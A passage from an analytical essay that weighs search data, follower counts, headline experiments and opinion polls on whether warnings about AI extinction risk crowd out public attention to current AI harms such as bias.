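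Even without that problem, a standard correction for 14 comparisons would make each interval about one and a half times as wide. The estimates for the Algorithmic Justice League and "AI ethics" would then no longer be distinguishable from zero. The estimate for Bender would still be distinguishable from zero, and the estimate for copyright barely would. Grunewald says copyright is uninformative, so the firmest remaining result is the one for Bender, a single linguist.

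The League's estimated effect of +0.3 is also odd given the estimate of −0.1 for Buolamwini, its founder and public face. People who discovered one because of the extinction warnings would probably have searched for the other too. The two intervals overlap slightly, so chance could explain the difference.

Lastly, the data contain only one surge. Other events in the spring of 2023 could be mistaken for its effect, and events in the autumn could distort the comparison of before and after. Buolamwini published a book, *Unmasking AI*, at the end of October 2023, which is a simpler explanation for the later searches for her name than concern about extinction. The model, as Grunewald describes it, also includes no delays, so it would not detect a gradual loss of interest in the following months.

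### Critics quoted as critics

Press coverage of the extinction warnings may explain Bender's result. Reporters needed someone to disagree with the warnings, and the best-known sceptics worked on current harms. Many of the statements that Grunewald collected, including Whittaker's and Raji's, responded to the warnings. The people who made them may have become better known because existential risk was in the news.

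That would make the advocates more visible, but it might not bring any attention to the harms they study. Suppose a television programme invites Bender for six minutes and she talks for five of them about why chatbots will not kill everyone. Many viewers will look her up, but they will have heard only one minute about data theft and bias. If the programme would otherwise have invited her to talk about bias for all six minutes, the warnings have crowded out her subject without making her less visible.

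The estimates fit this account loosely. The estimate for Bender is clearly positive, the one for "algorithmic bias" is positive but uncertain, and the one for "AI ethics" is slightly negative. The data are so noisy that this pattern may mean nothing. There are two better tests, which nobody seems to have run. One would use Google Trends' lists of related searches to see whether people who looked up an advocate also looked up a harm. The other would code what advocates talked about when journalists quoted them.

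Some of the names also attract searches for unrelated reasons. Whittaker runs Signal, so a dispute over encryption would lead people to search for her. The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and many who search for it are presumably students and job applicants.

### Twitter followers

Grunewald also measured how many followers advocates had gained on Twitter, now X, since just before ChatGPT's release. He found that they gained followers at least as fast during and after the surge as before it, and apparently faster. At least three had a sudden jump around that time or soon afterwards: Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-writes the newsletter AI Snake Oil. He presents the data as a graph, without a table of figures or a statistical model.

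If the surge had made people lose interest in these advocates, their growth should have slowed, so the finding does count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis. But follower counts are a poor way to detect competition. A user can start following Yudkowsky without dropping Bender, and people rarely unfollow anyone. An advocate whom everyone has stopped reading can keep almost all of her followers, so the count measures past interest better than present attention.

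Grunewald's graph also has no comparison group. All kinds of AI accounts probably grew in 2023, so advocates for work on current harms could have gained followers faster than before and still fallen behind other AI accounts. The jumps could also have come from rebuttals of existential risk, as with searches, or from a single widely shared post on another subject.

Follower counts became harder to interpret as Twitter changed. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so the platform was already changing at the start of the comparison. In 2023 the company ended the free data access that many researchers relied on. Many academics and journalists later moved to Bluesky or Mastodon, especially after the American election of November 2024. The platform, now called X, also shows users many posts from accounts they do not follow, which makes an advocate's follower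 count a weaker measure of her audience. If Bender's count stopped growing in 2025, it could mean that people had lost interest in her or that her readers had left X.

### Newer measures

Nobody appears to have repeated the search analysis with data from after 2023. Friedrich's *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI* appeared at about the same time as Grunewald's post and supports the same conclusion. It argues, mainly from the EU's AI Act, that AI ethics and AI safety both benefit when AI's risks get attention. It also reports a small survey but does not test the search results.

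Anyone repeating the analysis would have to account for changes in Google's data. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, found that the number of zeros in their set of influenza-related searches rose by 40 per cent at the start of 2024, possibly because Google changed its algorithm. If the same happened to searches for little-known advocates, the index for those searches would drop to zero more often, and a researcher could mistake this for a delayed effect of attention to existential risk. Djorno and colleagues also cite a report that an earlier change in January 2022 made later figures incomparable with previous ones. Grunewald's series starts that month, so he largely avoided the problem, but nobody can safely extend the series further back.

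Searches for existential risk are also hard to interpret. According to the post *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and returned to their earlier trend the next day. One commenter suggested that a European Commission consultation caused the rise, but conceded that the dates did not quite fit, since it opened on 6 June. Public interest seldom starts and stops so abruptly, so a fault in the data or automated searches, which Google admits can occasionally get through its filters, seem at least as likely to be the cause. A model like Grunewald's would count those eight weeks as a surge of public interest in existential risk.

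In July 2025 Google (2025) announced a trial version of a service that gives researchers consistently scaled search data, so that they can compare dozens of terms instead of five at a time. It covers only the previous 1,800 days, so from early December 2026 it will no longer reach back to January 2022. Researchers can also study a second surge, in the summer of 2026. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post about surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, suggests that awareness is rising faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's launch, but this is based on few data points.

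There is even less evidence on the other signs of visibility. No study appears to have tracked how often journalists quote advocates for work on current harms from before 2023 to the present, or counted how often such advocates testify to Congress compared with people known for work on existential risk. No one seems to have published a comparison of book sales either, and publishers seldom release sales figures. Such a comparison could be informative, since both sides have written for a general audience. Buolamwini's book came out in 2023, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

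TIME magazine's annual list of the 100 most influential people in AI is a more promising source because the number of places has stayed the same since the list began in 2023. Narayanan and his co-writer Sayash Kapoor were on the first list, as was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023). Nobody appears to have sorted the four lists by the danger each person is known for warning about. Such a count would depend heavily on the editors' taste, and an advocate who dropped off the list might have been replaced by a chip-maker or a film director rather than by an advocate concerned with a different danger.

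The 2026 list, published on 27 August after the break-in at Hugging Face, still featured people working on current harms. Sunnetci (2026), in *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026*, reports that it included labour advocates and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who campaigns for protections for artists. InfoCity's *CEO Nvidia не попал в рейтинг TIME100 AI 2026* (2026) adds that Paris Hilton was chosen for her work against deepfakes, the subject of a documentary she released with the journalist Laurie Segall. Neither Hilton nor Gordon-Levitt is among the advocates Grunewald tracked. If celebrities are becoming the best-known campaigners against some current harms, searches for Buolamwini or Gebru could fall while attention to the harms grows.

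## Experiments on public concern

Reading about existential risk does not seem to make people much less concerned about current harms. The main evidence is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. One experiment found that extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious current harms would be, but a larger follow-up did not. Opinion polls since 2023 also show no general fall in concern about current harms, though few track particular harms over time.

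### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic danger. A second group read five about current harms, which the paper calls "immediate risks", and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

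The control group provides what grant records and news archives lack, an estimate of what the readers would have said without the headlines.

Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi measured what they call capability by asking how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. They later decided that this question mixed up how likely a problem was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about its likelihood within the next ten years and its impact if it occurred. Study 3 included all three questions.

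In Study 3, participants rated current harms well above existential risks for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi summarized this as people being much more worried about present risks, but none of the three questions measured worry. Someone can think biased hiring software is far more likely than extinction and still worry more about extinction. The similar impact ratings are also strange if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may leave too little room at the top to express the difference.

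### The test of distraction

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The figures in brackets are P values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. A P value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: capability, 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
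| Existential risk: capability, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Current harms: capability, 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Current harms: capability, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Current harms: likelihood, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Current harms: impact, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates for current harms are positive. The exception, a 0.42-point drop in the impact rating in Study 2, is the best experimental evidence for the distraction hypothesis.

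Study 3 weakens that evidence. Its estimate for impact is +0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. An estimate with that P value lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so the standard error must be about 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or 0.146. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = −0.18 to +0.40

A fall of 0.42 lies well outside this interval, but a fall of 0.1 and no effect both lie inside it. Even the lower end, −0.18, is only 2 per cent of the distance from 1 to 10. But the headlines also had a modest effect on the rating of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, which rose by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the same study. A fall of 0.18 for current harms would be more than half as large as that rise.

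The two studies' estimates for impact also differ by 0.53 points. A gap this large would arise only about once in a hundred times if the true effect were the same in both. Differences between the studies may have contributed. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and people in that study rated one randomly chosen statement about current harms, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. A simple average of the two estimates is about −0.16, with an interval from roughly −0.35 to +0.04, which slightly favours distraction but doesn't establish it.

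In Study 2, the headlines made current harms seem less serious but more likely. If people had initially rated both likelihood and impact at 7 out of 10, the product of the two would have been 49 before the headlines and about 48 afterwards, so the expected harm would hardly have changed.

### Correcting for many tests

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, 27 of them for Study 2. With that many tests, as with Grunewald's 14 search topics, at least one P value would probably fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. Adjusted P values reduce the risk of such false positives.

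The article's figures fit the common Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the P values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. With 27 tests, it multiplies the smallest by 27 and the second smallest by 13.5. That would turn a P value of about 0.002 into the 0.051 for impact, and one of about 0.03 into the 0.37 for likelihood. If Hoes and Gilardi did use this method on all 27 tests, the fall in impact was the statistically strongest result in Study 2, with an adjusted P value 0.001 above the 0.05 threshold.

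This kind of correction makes it harder to claim an effect, which is a sensible precaution when researchers want to claim one. But the article's title claims there is no effect, and a stricter test makes that easier to report. A better way to support the title would be to decide in advance how large a loss would matter and then check whether the data exclude it. Study 3 excludes a loss of 0.3 points but not one of 0.1.

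The correction also weakens the case for complementarity. Extinction headlines led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing current harms in both studies that measured this, Studies 1 and 3, but only Study 1's increase remains significant after the adjustment. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes affect generalisation, a theory that would explain such an increase, in which worry about one danger spreads to others. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says that the extinction headlines seem to clearly increase concern about current harms, but only the Study 1 result supports that.

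### Rankings, other issues and petitions

Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank AI risks by impact in the first two studies, and also by likelihood in Study 2. Ranking forces participants to choose between risks, whereas separate ratings would let them give both bias and extinction a 9. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important other societal issues were, and gave participants a chance to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development.

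These outcomes bear more directly on the dispute than the separate ratings do, but the article's main text reports no results for them, and Study 3 did not include them. The data are public, so other researchers could report the missing comparisons.

Each would measure something slightly different. If extinction headlines pushed bias down the ranking, part of the drop would be automatic, as with the poll question in Zhu's study of the war and the deficit. The importance people gave to other issues would show whether the headlines drew concern away from subjects outside AI, such as health care or climate change. The petition measured behavior, not just stated opinion, but "responsible AI development" could mean fairness to one signatory and preventing extinction to another. Signing also takes only a few seconds and doesn't stop people from signing something else.

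### What five headlines can show

By February 2024, anyone who followed the news had already seen extinction warnings. If the 2023 surge in these warnings had lowered concern about bias, it would have done so in the control group too, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The experiments therefore estimate only the effect of five more headlines on people who had already lived through that surge.

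Participants also read five extinction stories in a row, which is more than most readers see at once, since such stories are a small minority of AI coverage. But they read them only once. A year of occasional headlines might have a larger effect, or people might get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

The control group read nothing, which is the right comparison for someone who sees extinction stories on top of their usual news. In a newspaper, though, crowding-out means that an extinction story replaces one about bias. Studying that effect would require comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about current harms. The article's text gives no estimate of this difference. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* interprets its chart as showing that extinction headlines raised concern about current harms at least as much as headlines about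 those harms did. If so, replacing stories about current harms with extinction stories would barely change readers' reported concern about those harms, though readers would learn less about how a biased system works or who is suing over it.

The sample is another limitation. A commenter on *Paper Summary*, a post about an earlier experiment on messages about existential risk, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 per cent had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi partly addressed this by balancing their samples for ideology and gender, but they do not mention balancing for education.

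Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a slightly larger preregistered experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but they studied beliefs about AI's economic effects and why AI has not become a polarising political issue. A commenter on the blog post points out that even if extinction warnings do not reduce concern about bias, stories about bias might still reduce concern about extinction. That question remains open, but Hoes and Gilardi have the data to check, since one of their groups read only about current harms.

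### A test of what moves people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used a forced-choice survey to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

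Each person answered 15 questions, for a total of about 16,000. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared roughly 3,500 times. A message would score zero if people chose it as most compelling exactly as often as least compelling.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last overall. In the results section, existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Weapons of mass destruction, which overlap with existential risk, did moderately well, so the low score for existential risk may reflect how people respond to talk of runaway AI more than how they respond to mass death.

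The ranking depends on a few sentences. One message, in which a user said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Existential risk was also tested with only three messages, and better writers might have produced more persuasive ones. No one in the test signed anything. The scores are relative, so existential risk would have come last even if its messages had moved many people, as long as the others moved more.

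Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about most current harms beat extinction warnings in head-to-head comparisons, which makes it harder to believe that such warnings draw public attention away from those harms. But this is indirect evidence on the distraction hypothesis, because the study did not test whether seeing an extinction warning changed people's interest in jobs or children. Messages about inequality and mental health also scored poorly, and the test had no theme on discrimination or surveillance, the subjects on which many critics of existential risk work.

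Trippenbach and his co-writers, who include staff of the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, want governments to reduce existential risk. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children instead, hoping that public pressure over these will lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe. If other advocates take this advice, some of the money for existential risk could pay for campaigns about current harms. Such campaigns might greatly help parents worried about chatbots but do little for people whom facial recognition has misidentified.

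### Opinion polls since 2021

Polls by the Pew Research Center and YouGov best cover the whole period. Pew has asked Americans the same general question six times, and YouGov has repeatedly asked about extinction.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% in April, 43% in November |
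| 2024 | 51% | 36% in late autumn |
| 2025 | 50% | Up since March |
| 2026 | 52% | – |

The first column comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Its exact dates show that the 14-point jump took place between December 2022 and early August 2023. ChatGPT spread and extinction warnings first surged during that period, so the poll cannot separate their effects.

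Concern about extinction then fell by about ten points in twenty months, while Pew's general measure hardly moved. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults and found 19 per cent very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. By November, the figures were 18 and 25 per cent (YouGov 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports a combined 36 per cent from YouGov's survey of 1,110 adults a year later. Pew's question does not cover what people are concerned about, so the answers could have stayed the same even if concern about extinction had replaced concern about bias.

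Polls about particular harms are more useful, and a later YouGov poll asked about both extinction and other effects of AI. Compared with March 2025, more Americans feared that AI would end the human race, and slightly more were very concerned about several other effects, though fewer expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. Both kinds of concern would rise if concern about one increased concern about the other, but they would also rise if news made AI in general look more alarming.

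Expectations of job loss across the whole economy have risen steeply. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. TechSpot (2026) reports that the share of people telling Pew they expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 to 71 per cent in two years. Gallup (2026) also found that concern about jobs had grown, while the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent. Surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory suggest that awareness of existential risk was growing over roughly the same period. These trends do not fit the idea that one concern simply displaces the other. There is less evidence on concern about discrimination or surveillance, for which no comparable series seems to exist. Pew and Quinnipiac also both conducted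 their surveys before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

Many people hold both kinds of worry at once. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked about technology in general, so its figures do not extend the series above. It found 41 per cent concerned that a technology would end the human race and 84 per cent concerned about misinformation. These add up to 125 per cent, so at least a quarter of respondents were concerned about both.

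Polls probably overstate how much people think about extinction, because the question brings it to mind. In July and August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. Only 9 per cent mentioned AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change. A year earlier, 17 per cent chose AI when YouGov offered it as one of several options. Polls that ask people whether they agree with a statement produce much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Since few people mention AI extinction unprompted, it is unlikely to be displacing much in their daily thoughts.

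Research on other dangers leaves some room for doubt. Most pandemic studies found that concern about climate change held up, but *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* also cites studies that found it fell during COVID-19 or armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

### From readers to institutions

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, responded to Hoes and Gilardi by publicly admitting that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reproduces his statement. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments did not persuade him. He thought the argument had not held up for either individuals' opinions or the coalitions of advocates that influence policy. On coalitions, he cited examples since Biden's executive order in which AI safety and AI ethics groups had benefited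 from each other despite being unwilling to work together.

The experiments test only the first version in Narayanan's distinction. Hoes told the university that discussion of long-term risk does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more cautious claim than the article's title.

Public opinion can affect institutions, but it has little opportunity to do so on AI. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. They cite research showing that when the public does not treat an issue as a priority, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. Committee chairs and foundation trustees hear far more about existential risk than the average Prolific user does, and if this finding applies to AI, steady public concern about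 bias does little to stop them from dropping the issue.

An experiment could get closer to the decisions of foundation staff and news editors by asking participants to divide a fixed sum. After reading the headlines, each participant could split $10 between a group that fights algorithmic discrimination, a group that works on existential risk and a malaria charity, and keep any remainder. If extinction headlines raised gifts to the existential risk group, the results would show whether the money came from the discrimination group, the malaria charity or the amount participants kept. Foundation staff and news editors could take a similar test using a mock grant budget or front page. They would be harder to recruit than Prolific users and might behave differently with real budgets, but their choices would bear more directly on the claims about grants and headlines.
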